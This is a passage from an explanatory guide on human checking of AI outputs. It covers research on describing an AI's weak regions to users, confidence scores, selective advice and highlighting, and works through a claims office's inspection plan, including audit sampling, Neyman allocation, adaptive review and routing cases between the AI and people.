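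Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on detecting traffic lights in photographs from a driving dataset. A simulated user who started out relying on the AI at random and then followed the rules for ten regions made errors on 17.8% of new images, compared with 18.9% when the groups came from Domino. The new method had no advantage in judging the sentiment of short texts from another dataset.

It was much less successful at recovering regions that the researchers had planted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 on the driving images and no more than 0.17 on any dataset. A rule can evidently reduce errors even if its region doesn't match the true boundary, but a user might then learn the wrong reason for the rule.

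To describe a region, the method gives a language model captions of 15 examples from inside it and 5 from outside, and prompts it to describe what distinguishes them. The method then searches for counterexamples, such as an image outside the region that fits the description well or one inside that fits it badly, and prompts the model again with these included. One region consisted of highways at night with no cars. The first description left out the absence of cars because the captions mentioned cars only when they were present. The algorithm then found a busy city street at night outside the region, and the description eventually specified clear and uncongested highways at night.

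### Teaching users before they start

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to tell the organisations that use them how accurate the systems are and which foreseeable circumstances could reduce that accuracy. Providers will also have to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limitations. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products. The National Law Review reported the postponement to these dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

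Putting an AI's limits into words can help. In an earlier study by some members of Mozannar and colleagues' team, participants saw examples from regions where an AI was weak or strong and described the regions themselves. Only half described them accurately, and those who did performed better.

In the newer study, participants received a lesson on each region before they began. They first tried an example from the region and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the region, the recommended rule, and how accurate people and the AI were there. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had answered wrong.

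The researchers tested these lessons on blurred versions of the driving images, with 50 people in each condition, and on multiple-choice questions from a range of subjects, with answers from GPT-3.5. In some conditions, the screen also displayed the relevant rule beside each case during the test. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
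| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with rules on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Person with AI, no lessons, with rules on screen | 81.4 | 69.8 |

In the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points and reduced the average time per image from 7.8 to 5.9 seconds. This improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who had the lessons and also saw the rules on screen used the button to accept the AI's answer on about two-thirds of images and were hardly more accurate than the AI.

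The lessons made no difference in the question-answering task. Showing people the rules without the lessons may have hurt their performance. Their accuracy was 5 points lower and they took 6 seconds longer per question, but the drop in accuracy was not significant after the correction.

It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement on traffic lights. Another group practised on examples from regions that Domino had found, without descriptions or rules, and scored 80.4%, only 2.2 points below the group with full lessons. That difference could easily be due to chance. The participants also took the test straight after the lessons, so the results don't show how much they would have remembered later.

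All participants, including those without lessons, had seen a summary that gave the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 86% on images with none. These figures are hard to use, because someone who can see that an image contains two traffic lights doesn't need the AI. The summary also gave 83% for images with no cars, which is more useful because people can often see whether there are cars even when they can't make out a traffic light.

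### Describing the weakness beside the case

A developer can display a description of the AI's behavior whenever a case falls in a weak region, so that users don't have to remember a lesson. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and the descriptions.

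Everyone judged 30 cases. The researchers made up the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of 10 cases from two weak regions. In the bird task, for instance, the AI confused two kinds of woodpecker. People in the third group saw a message on each of those 10 cases, such as a statement that the AI was 20% accurate for that type of case.

People given the descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews than people working alone, and about 8 points more accurate on birds. They were not significantly more accurate than the AI alone in any task. In the satellite task, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, and neither kind of help made a significant difference overall.

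The warnings helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people working alone, while people who also saw the warnings did not. They could tell the birds apart once they knew not to trust the AI.

For the reviews, the descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy in either weak region. Each review was either genuine or fake, so participants could have gotten 7 of the 10 cases right by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI. A warning may need to include advice on what to do as well as how often the system is wrong, especially if users have no good way to judge the case themselves.

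The descriptions also seemed to make people more willing to accept the AI's answers on cases that had no description. That was reasonable here, because the AI was right on 95% of those cases. But if a developer warns users about two weak regions and misses a third, users may check the third less than they would have with no warnings.

Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they said it was. So a survey of users might miss an improvement in how they use a system.

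### When a confidence score helps

A confidence score can pick out doubtful cases outside the regions the team can describe, but only if it is lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a score can match the actual frequency of errors and still be nearly the same for every case.

Suppose the insurance office can choose between three confidence scores for its 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. A narrow score gives half of the claims 94% and the other half 96%. It is calibrated, because 30 of the claims at 94% and 20 of those at 96% are wrong. A spread score, also calibrated, gives the 100 handwritten claims 70% and the rest 97.8%. An overconfident score gives the handwritten claims 98% and the rest 99.9%. The clerk checks 100 of the claims with the lowest confidence and notices 80% of the errors in them.

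| Score | Calibrated | Chance that a right output scores higher than a wrong one (ties count half) | Errors caught in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Yes | 55% | About 5 |
| Spread | Yes | 76% | 24 |
| Overconfident | No | 76% | 24 |

Random checks would catch 4 errors, so the narrow score is almost useless for choosing which claims to check. The overconfident score ranks the claims in the same order as the spread score, so it is equally good for this purpose. It is misleading only when the manager decides how many checks to pay for. A claim is worth checking if its chance of error is above 5%, and the overconfident score puts every claim well below that.

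Even a score that separates right outputs from wrong ones adds nothing if users already know what it is based on. The spread score would not help a clerk who always checks handwritten claims first.

In the traffic-light experiment, everyone who worked with the AI could see its confidence and a box around what it identified as a traffic light. Those who had no lessons were still slightly less accurate than either people or the AI alone. No group saw the AI's answers without its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether displaying the confidence made any difference. Mozannar and colleagues cite a study of income prediction in which displaying the estimated confidence of both the person and the AI improved performance. They also mention a method that changes the displayed confidence to make people rely on the AI more or less, but object that it deliberately misleads people about what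 the AI can do.

A language model can also express doubt in words. GPT-3.5 sometimes pointed out that a question could not be answered as written, for instance because it didn't specify which president. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that such remarks already helped people see when not to trust the model, which might explain why the lessons added nothing. They didn't test this explanation, and later models may differ from GPT-3.5 in how reliably they express doubt. A team that relies on a model's confidence also needs to test it again after each update, since Sheng and Lu found that a new version can give wrong answers to questions that the old one answered correctly and confidently.

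### An arbitrary score in college admissions

Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still score the same case differently. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied whether such differences affect decisions at a selective American university. In 2022, its admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 for the predicted chance of admission. The researchers had trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications, and they randomly chose which model's score to display. The officers didn't see the other model's score or any indication of how uncertain the displayed score was.

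The scores differed for 73% of applicants. The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference was not statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the decisions depended little on which score the officers saw.

However, the data are consistent with an effect large enough to matter to applicants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, and so few of these applicants got in that an increase of 1.1 points would raise their chances by about a quarter.

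Lee and colleagues also divided the applicants into twelve groups by the size of the gap and by which model gave the higher score. In one group of 1,099 applicants with a gap of three points, the admission rate was 5.3% when officers saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one. (The paper's table gives this difference a minus sign, but the admission rates show it should be positive.) This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with twelve groups compared. However, when the gap was five points, applicants were admitted less often when officers saw the higher score, whichever model it came from. It is hard to see why officers would follow a score when the gap was three points and go against it when the gap was five.

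Applicants with high scores were admitted more often overall, but this doesn't show that the scores influenced the officers. The models predicted admission from much of the same information the officers read, so the scores would match the officers' decisions fairly often even if the officers ignored the scores.

The university introduced the scores to help officers decide what to read first and to keep them from overlooking strong applicants. The experiment measured admissions, so the scores may have changed how officers spent their time without changing their decisions. The experiment also doesn't show how officers would have responded to a warning that the two models disagreed. The models disagreed most in the middle of the range, where decisions are hardest, so disagreement might be a useful sign that an application needs a closer look.

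### Warnings about unusual cases

A warning can also be based on the input alone. An algorithm may make large errors on outliers, cases unlike those in its training data, so people should correct its predictions more on outliers than on ordinary cases. *Warnings and Endorsements* found in online experiments that people don't vary their corrections enough. If the right correction is $2 on an ordinary case and $20 on an outlier, someone might correct both by $10 and be wrong by $8 and $10. Participants who saw both kinds of case ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those who saw only one kind.

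In a second experiment, a warning on outliers reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35%. An endorsement on ordinary cases, telling people that the values were within the normal range, reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. If mixing ordinary cases with outliers increased the distance as much as it did in the first experiment, people with both signals would still have been about 24% to 41% further off than people who faced only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the signals also worked when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

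These warnings are easy to produce because the developer only needs to know the range of the training data and doesn't have to collect errors. But the system may handle an unusual case correctly, and it can fail on cases within the normal range. For example, a range check would not flag an X-ray without a chest drain if the training data contained a few such X-rays.

### Giving advice only when it should help

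Users have less need to judge when advice is wrong if the system offers advice only when it is likely to improve their decisions. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 online participants. Each participant estimated the risk that each of 50 defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, for example by committing another crime. One algorithm estimated the same risk. After the participant made her own estimate, a second algorithm decided whether to show her the first algorithm's estimate, and if it did, she could change her answer.

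Noti and Chen trained the second algorithm on 6,250 earlier predictions by people to predict when the risk algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. It was correct 74% of the time and showed the risk algorithm's advice in 37% of cases. Participants accepted that advice 74% of the time. Another group saw advice on every case and accepted it only 31% of the time, partly because their own estimates were more often as good as the advice.

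On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.719 without advice, 0.770 with advice on every case and 0.781 with selective advice. The risk algorithm alone scored about 0.80. In another group, the researchers used the defendants' actual behaviour to show advice exactly when it was more accurate than the participant, and the score rose to 0.825. This is impossible in practice, but the result shows how much more people might gain from better decisions about when to advise them.

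Selective advice improved performance slightly overall, but it also changed the kind of mistakes people made. Compared with advice on every case, it reduced the share of law-abiding defendants whom participants wrongly rated as risky from 38% to 23%, but raised the share of violators they missed from 42% to 51%. About 30% of defendants in the full dataset broke their terms. At that rate, selective advice would lead to about 11 fewer false alarms and 3 more missed violators per 100 defendants. It would do more harm than good if missing a violator were at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

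### Highlighting what to look at

A system can also direct attention within a case by highlighting a few of its details. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) model an algorithm that sees every detail of a case and chooses which to show someone who has time for only a few. They argue that highlighting is easier to verify than a language model's summary, because the details come straight from the case. The algorithm can still leave out something important.

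Which details a tool should highlight depends on how the reader interprets the ones it leaves out. Suppose a tool highlights the date on a claim only when it looks wrong. A sophisticated reader who sees no highlight will infer that the date is probably fine. A naive reader doesn't consider why the tool chose the details it did, and guesses the rest from the ones she can see. Guo and Spiess prove that highlighting designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly for naive ones. They recommend designing for naive readers, whose best highlights are also much easier to compute.

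They simulated the method with data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. Highlighting up to ten details chosen separately for each home reduced the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ten. It also worked better than showing all 43 details, because some of them misled the reader more than they helped. These results depend on how the simulated reader forms her beliefs, and no people took part in the simulation.

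When someone is monitoring a live system, highlighting everything that might matter can overload her, and frequent false alarms can teach her to ignore the highlights. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, propose highlighting that takes account of what the user already knows. In their simulation, a person watches four delivery drones, each with eight readings such as wind speed and battery level. A program learns when to highlight a reading by trying to minimise

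(weighted differences between what the user believes and the actual readings) + *H* × (number of highlights).

*H* is the penalty for interrupting her with a highlight. A failed rotor has a weight of 100, compared with 1 for distance to the destination.

In one example, a drone met dangerous winds just as a faulty rotor started working again. The program highlighted the rotor. The simulated user looked at the wind speed and then at the rotor. Because she now knew about both, the program removed the highlight, even though the wind was still dangerous. A simple rule that highlights every critical reading for five seconds might have drawn her attention back to the wind and made her miss the change in the rotor.

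The program also failed to highlight some readings when it probably should have. It chooses highlights using a model of where people look, and if that model underestimates how likely a user is to notice a highlight, the program will use too few of them. Klößner and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and have not tested the program with real users yet.

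## Organising inspection around known failure modes

Once a team knows some of the areas where a system is weak, it needs a plan for which outputs staff will check each day. The plan lists the known failure modes, how to recognise the cases they affect, and what share of each group to check. The team also needs to reserve some checks for errors nobody has thought of, and to update the plan as results come in.

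### Writing the plan

The list of failure modes can start with logged corrections, complaints, what staff already know and any weak regions that an automated search has confirmed. Each failure mode then needs a trigger, which is a sign that a clerk or a program can see before anyone reads the output closely. For example, "the form is handwritten" works as a trigger, but "the system misread a digit" does not, because a clerk would have to do the check to find out.

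A trigger can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Suppose the insurance office's scanner flags 90 of the 100 handwritten claims and, by mistake, 60 typed ones. The 150 flagged claims contain about 28 errors, a rate of 19%. Checking a flagged claim then saves about $7.60 instead of $12, still far more than the $2 cost of the check. The ten handwritten claims that the scanner misses contain about three errors and stay among the other claims.

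The team then estimates an error rate and a loss for each group and chooses a check that suits the likely mistake. Comparing the amounts with the form will reveal a misread digit, but not a treatment that the system missed in a long medical file. The same clerk's detection probability can therefore differ greatly between failure modes.

Here is a plan for an office that also handles some large payments and long medical files, assuming that every check catches 80% of errors:

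| Likely problem | Trigger | Error rate | Loss from a missed error | Check | Saving per dollar | Checking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digits | Handwritten form | 30% | $50 | Compare amounts with the form ($2) | $6.00 | All |
| None known, but high stakes | Large payment | 2.2% | $500 | Recalculate the payment ($2) | $4.44 | All |
| Treatments left out | Long medical file | 60% | $50 | Read the file ($10) | $2.40 | All, if time allows |
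| None known | None of these | 2.2% | $50 | Compare and recalculate ($2) | $0.44 | Random audits only |

Most of the rates are either 0 or 100%. Sharing out the checks in proportion to the errors would waste many of them. The simpler office has 100 handwritten claims, 900 others and time for 100 checks. Handwritten claims contain 60% of the errors, so they would get 60 checks, and the office would catch about 15 errors a day. It would catch 24 by checking every handwritten claim, because those claims are more likely to contain errors than the others. A rate between 0 and 100% makes sense for the group where the budget runs out, or for a group the office wants to learn about.

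For each check, staff should record the group, the result, the kind of error, the version of the system, and whether a trigger or chance selected the claim. The manager needs the last item to estimate the system's true error rate. If an office checks 80 handwritten claims and 20 randomly chosen others, it will find errors in about 20% of the claims it opens, four times the true rate. To correct for this, she has to estimate the errors in each group separately. Staff notice errors in 24% of the handwritten claims they check and 1.8% of the others. Across all the day's claims, that would be 24 and 16 errors, or 40 in total. If staff notice 80% of errors, which she can test by planting known errors, the system makes about 50 a day.

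The manager can then revise the rates, perhaps once a month and after every update. She should stop checking a group if a new version has brought its error rate below the break-even rate, and move a group up the list if it turns out to be worse than she thought.

### What random audits cost and what they find

If the office moves 20 of its 100 checks from handwritten claims to random audits of the other 900, it will catch about 19.6 errors a day instead of 24, which costs it about $222 a day. If it pays for 20 extra checks instead, each one costs $2 and saves 89 cents, so the net cost of the audits is about $22 a day. Random audits are therefore much cheaper for an office that already has enough staff to cover its weak regions.

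Now suppose an update creates a new weak region of 50 claims among the 900, with an error rate of 40%. These claims will contain 20 errors a day, costing $1,000. An audit has a 50 in 900 chance of landing on one of them, a 40% chance that the claim is wrong, and an 80% chance that the clerk notices. Multiplying these gives about 1.8%. Over five days, the office does 100 audits, and the chance that at least one catches an error from the new region is

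1 − (1 − 0.0178)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 83%.

Without audits, the office would have to wait for a complaint.

The value of the discovery depends on what the office can do about it. With a fixed budget of 100 checks, the office could move 50 from handwritten claims to the new region and catch four more errors a day, worth $200. That is less than the $222 a day it gives up to keep the audits going. If the manager can pay for 50 more checks, those checks will save $700 a day after their own cost. If the developer can fix the fault, the office will save the full $1,000. An office that can only reassign its checks has much less reason to audit than one that can add staff, get the system repaired or do the affected claims by hand.

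After an announced update, the office should do its audits early. A hundred audits on the first day have the same 83% chance of catching an error from the new region as 20 a day for five days. Either schedule misses about 22 errors on handwritten claims that would otherwise have been caught, but auditing on the first day gives the office the answer up to four days sooner. The office still needs a few audits on other days to catch unannounced changes, such as a hospital's new invoice layout.

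Audits of the system's outputs don't show how well it would do work that the office never gives it. The office can also run the system on a few of the claims that staff process by hand and compare the answers, to avoid the abstention trap that Gans describes.

### What the caught errors have in common

A clerk can catch errors from a new weak region without realising that the region exists. In the five days after the update, the audits will catch an average of 1.8 errors from the new region and 1.7 from the rest of the ordinary claims. A clerk who corrects each one and moves on will not know that anything has changed.

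She can't learn much from the number of errors either. Before the update, five days of audits would have caught 1.8 errors on average, and four or more about one week in ten by chance. Even after the update, they catch four or more less than half the time. She is more likely to spot the problem if she notices that two of the errors came from dentists who use the same new form. But she can miss this evidence even when it is in front of her, like the seaweed farmers who never kept track of the size of their pods. The office's records should therefore include details that don't seem to matter yet, such as who sent the claim, which version of the form they used and how many pages it had. Somebody should also compare the week's errors to see what they have in common.

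She shouldn't wait for the audits to find more examples by chance. They have only a 26% chance of catching at least three errors from the region in five days, and a 69% chance in ten. Once she suspects a weak region, she can pull 20 more claims that use the new dental form, at a cost of $40. If she has found the weak region, she can expect to catch about six errors. If these claims are no worse than other ordinary ones, she has a 70% chance of catching none. Because the claims are fresh, they also test her description of the region, which might be wrong. If they support it, she adds a line for the new form to the plan.

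### Catching errors and estimating error rates

So far, the office has used checks both to catch errors and to learn how common they are. The best checks for one purpose are often poor for the other. To catch as many errors as possible today, the office should use all 100 checks on handwritten claims. But then it would learn nothing about the other 900 claims and could not estimate the system's overall error rate.

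The best allocation for estimating the overall rate comes from a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. If all checks cost the same, the number of checks in each group should be proportional to

(number of claims in the group) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the group's error rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a single result, counting an error as 1 and a right answer as 0. It is 0.46 for handwritten claims and 0.15 for the others. Multiplying by the size of each group gives 46 and 133, so about 74% of the checks should go to the ordinary claims. They are individually more predictable, but there are nine times as many of them. If the manager's estimate for ordinary claims is off by one percentage point, she will be wrong about nine errors a day, compared with one error for handwritten claims.

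The table compares four ways to use a day's 100 checks. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated overall rate, or how far the estimate typically is from the truth. The calculation assumes the manager knows the detection probability and corrects for the errors her staff miss.

| Checks on handwritten claims | Checks on other claims | Errors caught | Standard error, in percentage points |
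|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 24.0 | No estimate possible |
| 80 | 20 | 19.6 | 3.4 |
| 26 | 74 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

Using Neyman's allocation every day would be a poor choice for this office, because it would let through about 16 errors that staff could have caught. The second row is a reasonable compromise. One day's estimate is too rough to use, since the true rate is only 5%, but over 20 working days the standard error falls to about 0.8 points. An office that is still deciding whether to buy the system, and isn't yet paying claims with it, has no payment errors to catch and should use Neyman's allocation.

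A manager may also want to know how bad a group could be when checks of it have found nothing. If the true error rate is *p* and the checks miss nothing, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She can look for the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

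*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* clean checks, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Sixty clean checks put the limit at 5%, the office's break-even rate, and 300 put it at 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one set of checks in twenty would come out clean.

If staff notice only 80% of errors, the limit rises to 3/(0.8*n*), and she needs 75 clean checks to reach 5%. A reviewer who never notices errors will produce a clean run of any length, so the rule is reliable only if the estimated detection rate is accurate.

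Finding errors in the sample raises the limit, to about 4.7/*n* after one error and 6.3/*n* after two. With 20 audits a day, the office will probably find about two errors in the ordinary claims in five days. Allowing for missed errors, the limit is then nearly 8%, so she can't yet rule out that these claims are worth checking. After 20 days and seven errors, the limit is about 4.1%, and she can be fairly confident that they aren't worth checking.

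The limit applies only to the group the office sampled. Sixty clean audits of the ordinary claims would include only about three from the new weak region of 50 claims, far too few to draw any conclusion about that region. The limit also assumes that the system did not change during sampling.

### Moving the checks as results come in

A manager who revises the plan once a month may waste many checks between revisions. A program could recalculate the priorities after every check, but it needs some protection against misleading early results. If it always favoured the groups with the most errors found so far, it might stop checking an error-prone group because the first few checks happened to find nothing.

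One solution is to rank each group by its highest plausible error rate, known as its upper confidence bound. Suppose the office receives a new type of claim and the first five checks are clean. Staff might still find errors in as many as 45% of these claims, compared with 24% of handwritten claims, so the next check goes to the new type in case it is the worst group. If the checks stay clean, the upper bound falls just below 24% after the eleventh check, and the program returns to handwritten claims.

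In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) use the same principle for estimation. Their algorithm, TRD-UCB, is for an organisation that wants to know the average answer to each of many questions, such as how customers would rate its products. An AI system can predict everyone's answers cheaply, while asking people is expensive. For each question, the algorithm combines the two:

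estimate = average human answer + *λ* × (AI's average for everyone − AI's average for the people asked).

The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the AI's predictions track people's answers more closely. If the organisation has AI predictions for a very large number of people, the remaining variance is *A*/*n*. Here *n* is the number of human answers, and *A* is the variance of

(human answer) − *λ* × (AI prediction).

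Ye and colleagues call *A* the rectification difficulty. It measures how inconsistent the AI's mistakes are, rather than how large they are. If the AI rated every product exactly two points too high, *A* would be zero, and a couple of human answers would be enough to correct the ratings. But because every rating would be wrong, an organisation that wanted to catch wrong ratings would have to check them all.

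The value per dollar of one more answer to a question is *wA*/(*cn*²), where *w* is the question's importance, *A* is its difficulty, *c* is the cost of an answer, and *n* is the number of answers it already has. Suppose two questions have difficulties of 4 and 1, with *w* = *c* = 1, and each has 10 answers. Another answer is worth 0.04 for the harder question and 0.01 for the easier one, so the harder one takes priority until it has twice as many answers as the easier one. This gives Neyman's rule, which makes the number of answers proportional to √(*wA*/*c*). Because *A* isn't known in advance, TRD-UCB starts by collecting a few answers to every question, adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimated difficulty, and then repeatedly picks the question where one more answer looks most valuable.

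In a simulation with 100 questions of widely varying difficulty, the algorithm matched the accuracy of equal allocation with 18% to 23% fewer human answers. Both methods used the same AI predictions, so the entire reduction came from better choices about which questions to ask humans.

The saving was much smaller on real data. Ye and colleagues used 68 questions from a survey of more than 2,000 people, with GPT-4.1-mini predicting each person's answers. TRD-UCB needed at most 4.5% fewer human answers than equal allocation. With fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question, equal allocation was more accurate. Questions with only two possible answers caused most of the trouble. When the first few people happened to agree, the algorithm underestimated the question's difficulty and asked too few others to correct the mistake.

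The questions probably didn't differ enough for the algorithm to save more. The hardest had ten times the difficulty of the easiest, but it should get only about three times as many answers because of the square root. When the researchers made importance, cost and difficulty vary together, the algorithm's error was up to 40% lower than with equal allocation. All these tests drew repeatedly from answers people had already given. They don't show how well the algorithm would work if the AI model changed partway through, when adapting the inspection plan matters most.

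### When checking improves the system and the checker

TRD-UCB learns about an AI whose reliability stays the same. But people may get better at checking with practice, and developers can use their corrections to improve the system. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models how to allocate reviews when both happen.

In the model, four cases arrive in each period, and each goes through three stages, such as a technical assessment, a resource assessment and a compliance check. An AI handles every stage, and each stage has its own specialist. The organisation has time to review only one stage of one case per period. A case succeeds only if all three stages are right.

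At first, each AI is right 60% of the time, so only 21.6% of cases succeed. Each specialist initially corrects 40% of the errors she reviews, and each review has a 25% chance of raising that rate, first to 65% and then to 90%. Each successful correction has an 80% chance of raising the AI's accuracy at that stage, first to 75% and then to 90%.

The first review is worthwhile only because it might improve the AI. It has a 16% chance of correcting an error, and the correction matters only if the other two stages are right, which happens 36% of the time. Correction therefore adds 0.058 successful cases on average, less than the 0.083 that the specialist's time is worth. But the review also has a 12.8% chance of improving the AI, which would add 0.216 successful cases in every later period. Counting that benefit for just one period is enough to justify the review. The checking rule would reject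 it because the rule includes only the benefit of correcting the current error.

Over 30 periods, the best adaptive policy produced 10.85% more than choosing the stage at random each time, after subtracting the cost of reviews. It also produced 9.5% more than the best schedule fixed in advance, which took account of how fast people and AIs learn on average but could not respond when one AI happened to improve early and another lagged.

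A simple rule did almost exactly as well as the best policy. It sends the review to the stage with the least accurate AI and breaks ties in favour of the specialist who is best at correcting errors. Reviews stop once every AI has reached its maximum accuracy. In the final period, a review goes ahead only if its expected immediate benefit exceeds its cost, even if some AIs could still improve.

Almost all of the advantage over a fixed schedule depended on the AI learning from corrections, and the advantage was close to zero when only the specialists could learn. An office that buys a system it can't retrain should therefore expect little benefit from this kind of adaptation, although it may still gain from learning where the system is weak.

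Heydari also reports a gain of 30% over random choice when cases need five stages. Much of that gain comes from a low starting point, because only 7.8% of five-stage cases succeed at first. When the stages were accurate enough to keep the overall success rate the same as before, the gain stayed at about 11%. All these figures come from the model, with no real data. The model also assumes the organisation always knows how accurate each AI and specialist is. In practice, the organisation would have to use some of its checks to find this out.

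### Sending each case to the system or to a person

In the claims office, a person who checks an output sees the system's answer first. An organisation can also let the system decide some cases and people decide the rest. An earlier paper on radiologists favoured this approach. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), says that unless radiologists can learn to use AI predictions better, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

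*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at a larger prize. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates.

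In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right about 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by following it.

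This suggested a policy of letting the AI decide statements outside that range and sending the rest to people. A second stage tested five policies with new participants, who judged 40 statements each. The times below are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided alone as zero.

| Who decides | Correct | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% | 48 |
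| People, with the AI's probabilities | 72.3% | 45 |
| People, with one of three AI signals | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probabilities | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probabilities | 74.7% | 16 |

Dividing the statements improved accuracy and more than halved the time people spent. Showing people the AI's probabilities for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. For a team with limited attention, the last policy may be the best of the five because it took a fifth less time than the one above it.

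People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they were too sure of their own judgment. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's probabilities but too much to what they had found out themselves. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, although this seems to have done little harm.

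Another organisation could find its own cutoffs the same way, by showing people the AI's confidence, recording how often they are right at each level, and automating the cases where they do worse than the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used such measurements from the first stage to predict the accuracy of all five policies, and their predictions were within 1.6 points of the results.

Copying their cutoffs would be risky, though. A statement with a 69% chance of being true counts as confident here, so the AI decides it alone and is wrong 31% of the time. That error rate is acceptable only because the participants would have been wrong at least as often and the researchers counted every error equally.

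If all errors became ten times as costly, the same cutoffs would still give the fewest errors and the lowest loss. They should change if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a statement has an 80% chance of being true, and a person would judge it correctly 78% of the time, whether it is true or false. If all errors cost 1, the AI should decide, because its expected loss is 0.20 and hers is 0.22. Now suppose that calling a false statement true costs 9. The AI would lose 1.8 on average by calling the statement true and 0.8 by calling it false. The person's expected loss is

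0.22 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9) ≈ 0.57,

so she should decide. The AI is just as confident as before, but its confidence is no longer high enough to make either answer safe.

The cutoffs would also be different with a better checker. The participants were members of the public who spent less than a minute on each statement. A professional fact-checker might find mistakes that they missed, even where the AI is confident. If errors are serious enough, it could be worth paying a professional to check those statements too.

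Dividing cases by confidence is most dangerous when the system's confidence is wrong. The researchers calibrated GPT-4o on statements from the same database they used in the experiment, but an office's claims may change after it calibrates its system. If a new weak region of 50 claims appeared, the system might report 98% confidence on them and be right only 60% of the time. Accuracy across all 900 ordinary claims would fall only from 97.8% to 95.7%, so a manager who looked at the average might not be alarmed. The office would go on paying these claims without anyone reading them. It therefore needs to include automated cases in its random audits, however confident the system is.

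## Whether the checker catches the error

The insurance office's plan catches 24 errors a day only if the clerk notices 80% of the mistakes in the handwritten claims she checks. If she notices none, the office has spent $200 and the wrong payments go out with a person's approval.

The checker's chance of catching an error depends on what else she has to do, how often she finds one, what she has just read and what she knows.

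### Why people miss errors in front of them

Other tasks can take a checker's attention away. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The automation occasionally missed a fault, and participants were supposed to step in. Those whose automation had constant reliability noticed about a third of these failures, while those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability noticed about four-fifths. When the gauges were the only task, people noticed nearly all of the failures, so they were clearly able to spot them.

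In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it. They also reviewed automation bias, the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for evidence. This bias leads people to miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

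People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, partly because they gave up sooner.

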